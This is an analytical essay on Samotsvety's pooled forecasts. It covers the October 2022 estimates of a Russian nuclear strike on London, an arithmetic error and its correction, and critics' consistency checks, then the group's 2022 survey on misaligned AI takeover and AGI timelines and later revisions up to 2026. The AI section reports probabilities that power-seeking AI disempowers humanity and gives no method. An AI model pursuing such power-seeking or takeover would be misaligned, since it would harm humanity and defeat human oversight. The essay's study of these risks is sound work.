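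In October, trimming raised the London figure by a factor of 1.7, less than in March, when it raised the headline estimate almost eightfold. It raised the estimates for the first two steps but lowered the third from 22% to 14%. At that step, C's odds were 666 to 1 in favour and F's were 499 to 1 against, so together they count like two forecasts of just over 50%, and dropping them lowers the result.

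The order of operations affects the median most, lowering it from 0.053% when the answers to each step are pooled first to 0.005% when each person's steps are multiplied first. C, D, E and F each gave a very low answer to at least one step, but not all to the same one, and the median answer at every step came from someone else. Once each person's steps are multiplied, those four have the lowest products, and the median is one of them. The arithmetic mean behaves differently because A alone accounts for 87% of it when the steps are multiplied first.

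The published figure also depends heavily on who took part. The group's own rule gives 0.008% for London without A and 0.064% without D. The rule had already dropped D's answers to the first two steps, but without D it drops C's instead. Samotsvety acknowledged this sensitivity and said it was working on adding forecasters. By 19 October, Sempere had polled a few more people, whose estimates were lower than the original pooled figure. He thought pooling them with the others would be less meaningful because everyone had answered at a slightly different time.

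Outside forecasts offer some check on the first step. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month?* (2022), 129 forecasters gave a 7.7% chance for the month from 6 October. It makes sense that this is somewhat higher than Samotsvety's 5.3%, because the question also counted nuclear tests. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket put offensive use by the end of the year at about 6%. Swift Centre, a similar forecasting group that shared about two members with Samotsvety's panel, estimated a 9.1% chance of a hostile detonation in Europe within six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022) judged Samotsvety's estimate a little higher than Swift Centre's, but not embarrassingly far off. None of these forecasts tests the later steps, where the choice of rule matters most.

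### The missing forecast

The figures above are the corrected ones. The first version of Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 8.6% within a month and 23% within a year. A commenter recomputed the monthly figure from the published list, got 5.3%, and thought 23% looked too high as well. Sempere agreed, explained that he had been "missing the last estimate", and corrected the post the day after it appeared.

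Leaving out G's 7% would not by itself have caused the error. The rule then leaves four forecasts for the first step, and their geometric mean is 4.9%, which is below the correct 5.3%. It seems that someone also took the fifth root of the product of those four odds instead of the fourth. That gives 8.59%, and the same mistake gives 22.94% for the yearly figure. Both match the first version to the last published digit.

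Taking one root too many is the same as adding a forecast with odds of 1, or 50%, so the missing person was in effect counted as giving even odds to a nuclear attack within the month. Sempere did not describe the calculation, so this explanation is an inference, but it also reproduces the first London figure. The second step becomes 4.5% instead of 2.5%, and the third stays at 14% because G's real answer there was 50%. Multiplying 8.6%, 4.5% and 14% gives 0.055%, as in the first version.

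The correction reduced the apparent rise in risk since March from roughly fivefold to 1.6-fold, which the group rounded to 2. The group's March figures implied a 0.012% chance of a strike on London within a month. At least one reader had cited the "5x higher" number from the first version of the update as a reason to raise their own estimate. The corrected comparison is still loose, because the October figure allows up to three months and covers only wars that start with nuclear use in Ukraine.

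The size of the rise had also started an argument within the group. Sempere thought such a large change meant the March forecast had not allowed for how much the situation might shift, and that the group should perhaps give probabilities closer to 50%. Others answered that the March forecast had covered only March, and that events might have taken one of the worst 10–20% of possible paths. After the correction, Sempere moved the discussion to a footnote.

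At least one other number may be left over from the mistake. The post advises readers to leave major cities if Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, because that would multiply the risk by about ten. The multiplier is 12 if the first step has a probability of 8.6%, but 19 with the corrected 5.3%, which strengthens the advice to leave then.

The corrected post still misreports Scoblic's March forecast, giving a 5% monthly chance of a nuclear exchange instead of 0.10%. Combined with his 65% chance that an exchange would include a strike on London, this implies a 3.2% monthly chance of such a strike, about 50 times his real figure of 0.065%. Forecaster A's answers imply a risk about 25 times as high as Scoblic's real figure, but readers could have concluded from the error that Scoblic was far more pessimistic than any of the seven forecasters.

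The group estimated that someone staying in London would lose an expected 2 to 300 hours of life. WIRED reported Sempere's estimate of about 40 micromorts over one to three months, in a passage that Samotsvety reprinted on its list of press mentions. Multiplying 0.019% by the March figures for failing to escape (25%) and for dying (78%) gives 37 micromorts. The calculator in the October post defaulted to a 50% chance of escape, which would double that result.

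### Checking the forecasters against themselves

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter, Dan Keys, who tested whether each forecaster's answers were consistent with one another. Keys first looked at how much the forecasters disagreed. Forecaster A's odds of nuclear use in Ukraine were 369 times D's, and this was one of the questions with the closest agreement. The ratio between the highest and lowest odds was about 43,000 for spread beyond Ukraine, 330,000 for London and over a million for the direct question. Keys thought disagreement this large called for a closer look at the answers before pooling them.

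Forecaster D's odds for the conflict spreading within a month were 130 times lower than the next lowest, and on the yearly version of the question they were about 1,500 times lower. Forecaster C's odds for London were 666 times higher than the next highest. Keys found both forecasters' answers implausible.

Keys then compared the monthly answers with the yearly ones. E gave a 1% chance that the conflict would spread within a month of nuclear use and a 15% chance that it would spread within a year. E's answers therefore implied that if the conflict spread within the year, there was only a 7% chance of it happening in the first month. C's answers implied 9%, and everyone else's implied at least 50%. On the London question, E's answers implied 17% and F's implied 20%. Keys expected nuclear escalation to be much faster than these low figures implied.

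The last check compared each forecaster's direct answer for London with the product of their estimates for the three steps. The two roughly agreed for A, B and G. The direct answer was 8 times higher for E, 20 times for D, 25 times for F and 48 times for C. Only A, B and G passed all the checks, and each of the others failed at least two.

The pooled figures had the same mismatch, 0.066% versus 0.019%. Sempere had expected the multiplied figure to be higher, because it allows each step its own month, while the direct question requires everything to happen in October. He considered a threefold difference fairly normal for such unlikely events and gave more weight to the multiplied steps.

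The direct question also covers routes that don't begin in Ukraine. Keys acknowledged this but still expected the two answers to be close. The group had asked about those routes separately, however, and the answers clear two of the four forecasters on this check. C gave London a 0.125% chance of being hit in October even if Russia used no nuclear weapon in Ukraine. C's implied total is therefore:

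0.98 × 0.125% + 0.0026% = 0.1251%

This is exactly C's direct answer. One forecaster argued that most of the risk came from accidental launches after false alarms, which fits these numbers well. D's answers also agree, to within rounding. E's and F's direct answers are still about 5 and 9 times too high.

Adding the other routes to each forecaster's total and then pooling with the group's rule gives 0.034%. This narrows the gap with the direct figure from threefold to twofold, so part of the mismatch arose because the questions covered different things, not because the forecasters answered carelessly.

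### Filtering or pooling?

Keys concluded that not all of the seven had thought carefully enough about the questions, and that the maths was "mainly just helping to filter out" the careless answers. But Keys credited the rule with keeping the final estimate plausible and generally within the range of the three forecasters who had passed.

For London, though, the pooled figure of 0.019% is below that range, since the totals for A, B and G are 1.6%, 0.054% and 0.18%. If the group had applied its rule to those three alone, trimming would have left the middle answer at each step (7%, 9% and 40%), giving a total of 0.25%, or 13 times the published figure. Three people are a very small panel, and their answers could be consistent but still wrong. Even so, the forecasts that Keys doubted clearly had a large effect on the result.

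Sempere replied that some of the inconsistency came from working quickly, like an emergency response team. He was less worried than Keys because the rule had already excluded the highest and lowest answers. It had removed the two isolated answers, C's 99.85% and D's 0.001%. But it kept C's 0.13% and E's 1% for the conflict spreading, and E's 2% for London, all of which Keys had questioned for being so low relative to the yearly answers. It also dropped A's 27%, though A had passed every check.

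Yagudin agreed that some of the outliers were implausible but warned against assuming that outliers are wrong. He recalled giving 10–20% to a tie in a national election, and 20–30% in a US Supreme Court case, when the crowd's forecasts were near zero. He admitted that he had also sometimes been badly wrong when he disagreed with the crowd. He found the low monthly answers suspicious but thought they could be right, because the shock of a nuclear explosion might halt the fighting and bring everyone into emergency talks. He was not surprised that the direct and multiplied answers differed, since people are bad at judging such small probabilities unless they break them into steps. He thought the group should have checked for this mismatch beforehand and discussed it with the forecasters.

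Keys suggested going back to the people with unusual answers, asking whether they stood by them, and hearing their reasons. Otherwise the group would discard a real insight along with the mistakes. Keys also thought the timing deserved more attention, because someone who plans to leave London after a nuclear strike on Ukraine needs to know whether to stay away for two weeks or six months.

In the Forecasting Newsletter for October 2022, Sempere wrote that the probability of Russia using a nuclear weapon seemed much lower than when the group had made its estimate.

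## The September 2022 estimates of AI catastrophe

The AI survey grew out of a book review. In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), Eli Lifland argued that the philosopher William MacAskill's book underestimated the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Lifland added that Samotsvety had been discussing a report on this risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He had expected much scepticism, but almost all the forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. A reader, Peter Wildeford, asked for the group's numbers. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed two months later, separately asked for forecasts on three related questions. Lifland put all five questions to the group, and eleven people, including him, answered.

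A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. In a takeover, such systems take control away from humanity. APS-AI is Carlsmith's term for AI that is advanced, planning and strategically aware. It outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research or hacking, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do. Transformative AI, or TAI, usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

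The takeover question was conditional on no other catastrophe happening before APS-AI exists, and the question about transformative AI had a matching condition. The FTX Foundation's questions had no such condition. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that changes the world about as profoundly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour would. One of them covered any existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) caused by AI, including one without a takeover.

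### Undoing the trimming

| Question | Pooled, 11 people | Range | Untrimmed | Pooled, 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 3–91.5% | 27% | 14% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 45–99.5% | 84% | 86% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | 42% | 23% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 32% | 26% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 72% | 77% |

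Samotsvety published every column except the untrimmed one. The group did not release the individual forecasts, as it did for the October nuclear update, but when a commenter asked whether the ranges include the dropped forecasts, Lifland said that they do. That is enough to undo the trimming. The 25% pools the nine middle forecasts and corresponds to odds of 1/3. The dropped forecasts, 3% and 91.5%, have odds of 0.031 and 10.8. Putting them back gives

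((1/3)⁹ × 0.031 × 10.8)^(1/11) = 0.37

which is a probability of 27%. The same calculation gives the rest of the column.

Trimming made little difference here, whereas in March it had raised the nuclear estimate almost eightfold. The odds in the lowest takeover forecast were about one-eleventh of the pooled odds, and those in the highest were about 32 times the pooled odds, so the two forecasts mostly cancelled out.

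The arithmetic mean can't be recovered exactly, but it can be bounded. The nine forecasts between the extremes of 3% and 91.5% pool to 25%, so their arithmetic mean must be between 25% and about 40%. Including the two extremes, the mean of all eleven is between about 29% and 41%. Lifland said that on a few questions there were one or two outliers at each end while the other forecasts were fairly close together. If the takeover question was one of these, the mean is probably near 29%, and the choice of pooling rule would have changed the headline estimate by only a few points.

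One forecaster gave transformative AI a 99.5% chance by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe, but nobody went above 80% for AGI by 2100 without that assumption. The first forecaster's AGI estimate must therefore have been at least 19.5 points lower, either to allow for an earlier catastrophe or because the FTX Foundation's definition seemed harder to meet.

### The five who came from outside effective altruism

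Lifland worried that readers would attribute the high numbers to in-group bias, since many people in effective altruism already believed that AI was dangerous. He therefore separately pooled the forecasts of the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety. Most of them had hardly engaged with it at all. Their pooled estimates were 14% for takeover and 23% for existential catastrophe given AGI, each a little over half of the full group's estimate.

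These five gave slightly higher chances of transformative AI and AGI by 2100 than the full group did, though they were less confident about AGI within 20 years. They disagreed with the full group mostly about how dangerous powerful AI would be.

Lifland used the same rule for the subgroup, so each of its figures combines three people's forecasts after trimming. If one of those three had given odds three times as high and still not been trimmed, the 14% would have been 19%. The same change by one of the nine people behind the main figure would have raised it from 25% to 27%.

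Given the untrimmed total, the other six forecasters' estimates must pool to somewhere between 25% and 50%, depending on which subgroup the extreme forecasts came from. The two subgroups clearly differed, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The five forecasters in the subgroup were also not outsiders, since all of them had joined the group and several had become more involved in effective altruism after joining. Most of the eleven had at least read Carlsmith's report, which the group discussed section by section over several weeks. Nuño Sempere, who took part in the survey, later described a deeper selection problem, in which people who find the case for AI risk absurd on first hearing tend to move on to other things, so nobody spends years building the best case against it. Sempere put his own estimate of doom at around 10% and thought that an estimate of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes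 was probably wrong.

### Readers' questions

One reader pointed out that Metaculus put the risk at 2–2.5%, about a tenth of Samotsvety's figure, and asked whether one group was biased or forecasts of such risks were simply unreliable. The Metaculus number came from a series about catastrophes that kill a large share of humanity, while an AI could take control without killing that many people. Samotsvety's question also assumed that no earlier catastrophe had occurred. Both differences push Samotsvety's number up, but their effect would have to be very large to account for a tenfold gap.

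Lifland answered that Metaculus deserved little weight on this subject because the site rewarded people for making shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Another commenter noted that Lifland was about as accurate on Metaculus as the whole crowd, even though he had answered a very large number of questions, so if the other members were as good, their pooled forecast should comfortably beat the site's. Someone else repeated an old joke that nobody loses points for a wrong forecast if the world ends.

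Several readers asked about the width of the ranges. Lifland replied that wide ranges are common on questions this hard, and that a narrow range would have made him suspect that people were copying each other. Misha Yagudin added that even one person's estimate can vary a lot. Carlsmith had written that his own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

One commenter suggested a histogram of the individual forecasts. Another asked how uncertain each forecaster was, since pooling that uncertainty might change the headline estimate. Lifland could answer only for himself. His estimate of takeover by 2100 was 35%, but he could see himself ending up anywhere between 10% and 90% after more thought and discussion, a range nearly as wide as the one across all eleven forecasters. He said a later post might include better information about uncertainty. He also left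 out the forecasters' reasons because they did not have time to write them up. This seems to me a bigger loss than the lack of a histogram, because without the reasons a reader cannot tell whether the person at 3% and the person at 91.5% disagreed about the technology, about politics or about what counts as a takeover.

Lifland ranked how much weight he would give to different forecasts of AI risk when deferring to others:

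1. individuals with great judgment who have spent a very long time on the question, such as Carlsmith or the researcher Ajeya Cotra
2. Samotsvety's pooled figures
3. the pooled figures of superforecasters, people with top records in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments
4. AI experts with great judgment who have not spent much time forecasting the risk

Lifland gave little weight to anything else, including surveys of AI researchers, whose answers had varied greatly with the wording of the question. When a reader asked what survey results would change his mind, he said his 80% estimate for AGI by 2100 might fall to 70% if experts gave fairly coherent answers averaging about 25%.

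Readers argued most about Lifland's ranking of Samotsvety above the superforecasters. Lifland pointed out that the group's three founders had finished ahead of every superforecaster on INFER. He also gave two examples of superforecasters doing badly. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, they put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while he put it at 55%. During the Delta wave of COVID-19, they gave a 14% chance that average daily cases would pass 140,000, and the peak was about 150,000. A commenter objected that anyone can find a few bad forecasts by a good group after the fact, and that a fair test would choose the questions in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would be excited to see a tournament between the two groups.

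One commenter, a superforecaster, conceded that superforecasters don't always try as hard as they could, because nobody pays them to study every question in depth. The commenter thought Samotsvety was close to an ideal group but lacked the diversity and more sophisticated pooling algorithms of Metaculus and Good Judgment, both of which the commenter considered less important than effort by well-calibrated people. The recovered figures support this view of the algorithms, since even removing the trimming changes the takeover figure by only two points. Diversity looks more important, given how far apart the two subgroups were.

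### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, a much larger group worked on similar questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The institute reported that the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The domain experts' median for extinction was 3%.

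The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, a far stricter test than a takeover. A survey at the end of the tournament allows a closer comparison, because its definition of AGI was almost the same as the FTX Foundation's. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and the experts gave 6% and 7%. Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe under the same condition. The superforecasters also thought AGI was much further off, with only a 13% chance by 2070, but this can't explain the gap, because the risk estimates all assume AGI arrives by then. Some of the gap must come from the difference between extinction and existential catastrophe, and the rest comes from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be.

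Samotsvety's rule would have been hard to apply to the tournament's data. On extinction from AI by 2030, at least one superforecaster's answer appeared as exactly zero, and dropping one forecast at each end would not help if several people had entered zero. Very high answers, on the other hand, can distort the arithmetic mean. One superforecaster initially answered 21.9%, which by itself would put the mean of fewer than a hundred people above 0.2%, more than 2,000 times the final median of 0.0001%. The median avoids both problems, but it does not reflect how high the highest forecasts are.

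When the tournament's results came out in 2023, a Forum reader asked how much weight Samotsvety's estimates still deserved. One of the presenters replied that the tournament had more participants and gave them incentives to be accurate. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Those who did best at this gave lower estimates of the risk. In Samotsvety's favor, the presenter guessed that its members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology.

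The scoring evidence is weaker than it sounds. Superforecasters beat the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. Some participants complained about the quality of the work. One recalled a teammate who forecast that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future, and others saw people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Another said he had been counted as a superforecaster although he wasn't one.

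Critics of the experts could point out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and that the background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median of 3% might partly reflect those numbers. But one early check favoured the experts. They expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $65 million, while the superforecasters expected $35 million, and GPT-4 had already cost roughly $60 million. This is evidence that the experts better understood the pace of AI investment, though a forecast of catastrophe also depends on other things.

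### Revisions in 2023 and 2024

Samotsvety revised its AGI forecasts in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, at the request of Epoch AI. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, published the forecasts of all eight participants. This time the group did not trim, and it reported several averages side by side:

| AGI by | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Individual forecasts |
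|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 31% | 30% | 20–40% |
| 2050 | 63% | 63% | 44–75% |
| 2100 | 81% | 82% | 67–93% |

With no forecasts near 0% or 100%, the pooling rules agree to within a percentage point. The forecasters' dates for a 50% chance of AGI averaged 2041. The post called the September figures "a bit lower", but in September the group had given AGI only a 32% chance by late 2042. Part of the change may come from a new definition, which counted an AI as AGI if it could pass a demanding Turing test in which judges tried hard to identify it as an AI. A commenter objected that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy. Yagudin answered that the forecasters had followed the spirit of the definition rather than its letter.

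Yagudin and colleagues attributed the change to members having had more time to think, having used the latest systems themselves, and relying less on general base rates and more on imagining how progress would go year by year. They also warned that the members most interested in AI might have been the most likely to take part, and that the group's track record came mostly from questions that resolve within a year. Epoch AI nevertheless rated the forecast the best of the judgment-based forecasts in its review of AI timelines.

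In October 2024 the group returned to AI risk with a nearer deadline. Samotsvety (2024) asked for the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. Six people answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The published figure, 9.7%, is the geometric mean of the odds without trimming. Trimming would have given 11%, the median is 13% and the arithmetic mean is 17%, so the choice of pooling rule matters more here than it did for the timelines.

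In the comments, one forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't. That comes to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%, the highest of the six answers. Another forecaster's estimate kept moving between 0.2% and 20%, and the forecaster joked about taking a geometric average of their own opinions. The geometric mean of those two numbers is 2% and the arithmetic mean is about 10%, both of which are on the list of answers.

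### How members report forecasts now

Sempere now publishes a weekly brief at Sentinel, a team that looks for early signs of global catastrophes. The brief presents forecasts much as Samotsvety did, with a pooled figure followed by a range. In April 2026, for example, Sempere (2026) reported a 14% chance (5% to 25%) of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion in damage within a year. Sentinel explained to a reader that the main figure is a geometric mean and the range runs from the lowest individual forecast to the highest.

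The brief sometimes also explains the estimates behind a range. The same issue put the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 1.6% if states didn't adopt a plan to elect the president by popular vote, and 2% if they did. It noted that one forecaster's estimate rose much more, from 2.5% to 7%. Readers of the 2022 AI survey couldn't see such disagreements.

Lifland now forecasts at the AI Futures Project, a research group whose authors give separate forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave individual dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

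The project pools forecasts from different methods rather than from different people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used three methods to predict when the automated coder would arrive, based on: how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Each author chose weights for the three methods, and the model took a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, the kind of rule that Jaime Sevilla had recommended for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The authors then used their own judgment to adjust the results. Brendan Halstead, for instance, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

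By November 2026, these forecasts put advanced AI much sooner than the 2022 numbers had. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by then. They now gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They reported this as a range across authors rather than pooling it. In September 2022, the highest of Samotsvety's eleven forecasts for AGI within twenty years had been 70%.
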